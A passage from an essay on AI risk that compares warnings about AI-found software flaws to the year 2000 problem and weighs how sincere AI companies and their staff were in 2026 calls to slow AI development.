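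People still disagree about what that showed. Some call the warning a hoax and point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which prepared less and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries depended less on computers and received corrected software from the same international suppliers. Programmers could at least test the warning in advance by setting a machine's clock forward and watching the program fail. This proved that the fault was real, but not that thousands of such faults would together have caused a catastrophe.

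The evidence about AI and software flaws resembles the evidence about PHP2Shell. Engineers can confirm each flaw, but the total harm if nobody fixed them remains a matter of judgement. In other respects, the comparison makes the sceptics' case look stronger than it is. The year 2000 problem had a known deadline and no opponent, so a repaired program stayed repaired. Attackers with AI look for new flaws after each repair, and there will be no date when everyone can see that the danger has passed.

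### Judging people by what they do

In a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed it within a day or so, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

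The statement didn't ask any company to slow down at the time, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Signing therefore carried little risk for most people, although more than a fifth of the early signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some expected signing to harm them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count showing that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed by the first evening. The other 96% overall may have disagreed or may not have seen it yet. The letter is good evidence that people at the top of these companies were worried about the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence of how worried a typical employee was.

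The executives went further on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. These rivals rarely agree, but they now accepted, at least in words, that they should grow more slowly.

The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Berkowitz also reports that Musk had a commercial tie to Amodei, since Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Executives would have endorsed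 the essay whether they were frightened or protecting their companies.

Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted the companies to ask for nothing in return, and that he would rely on product liability instead of government approval.

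Slowing down alone would be much stronger evidence that a company is sincere than carrying on would be that it is insincere. A company that sincerely feared disaster might still refuse to slow down alone, because a less careful rival would take the lead and the danger would remain. If a sincere company would slow down alone 10% of the time and an insincere one 1% of the time, slowing down would multiply the odds of sincerity by ten, while carrying on would lower them by only about a tenth.

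The companies' conduct has been mixed. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August over cybersecurity concerns, and Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf notes that Amodei, by contrast, was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models by the end of November.

Anthropic kept one promise from the essay. In October it announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Karpf had already doubted that such evaluators could stay independent. He argued that bank supervisors have legal authority, while evaluators who work inside a company by invitation may come to hope for a job there. The October arrangement makes Anthropic's claims easier to check, but it doesn't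 give the evaluators any power to stop the company.

Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable". In *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026), cybersecurity specialist Rob T. Lee tests how seriously people take such warnings by asking who is cashing out their retirement account. If nobody is, he concludes, "we believe in a better future than we admit", though he doesn't think the risk is zero.

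Asking why someone hasn't emptied their retirement account is a good challenge to people who say they are nearly certain that everyone will soon be dead, but it doesn't work against people who accept Hinton's figure of 10%. An American under about 60 who empties such an account normally pays a 10% penalty, so $100 becomes $90, before income tax that is due sooner or later anyway. By Hinton's figure, someone who leaves the money there has a 90% chance of living to spend the $100. That is also worth $90 on average, so any investment growth makes leaving it the better choice.

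Fear of large-scale cyber damage would not lead anyone to empty a pension, but a hospital that took that fear seriously would keep offline copies of its records and practise working for a month without its network. Researchers could find out how many hospitals do this.
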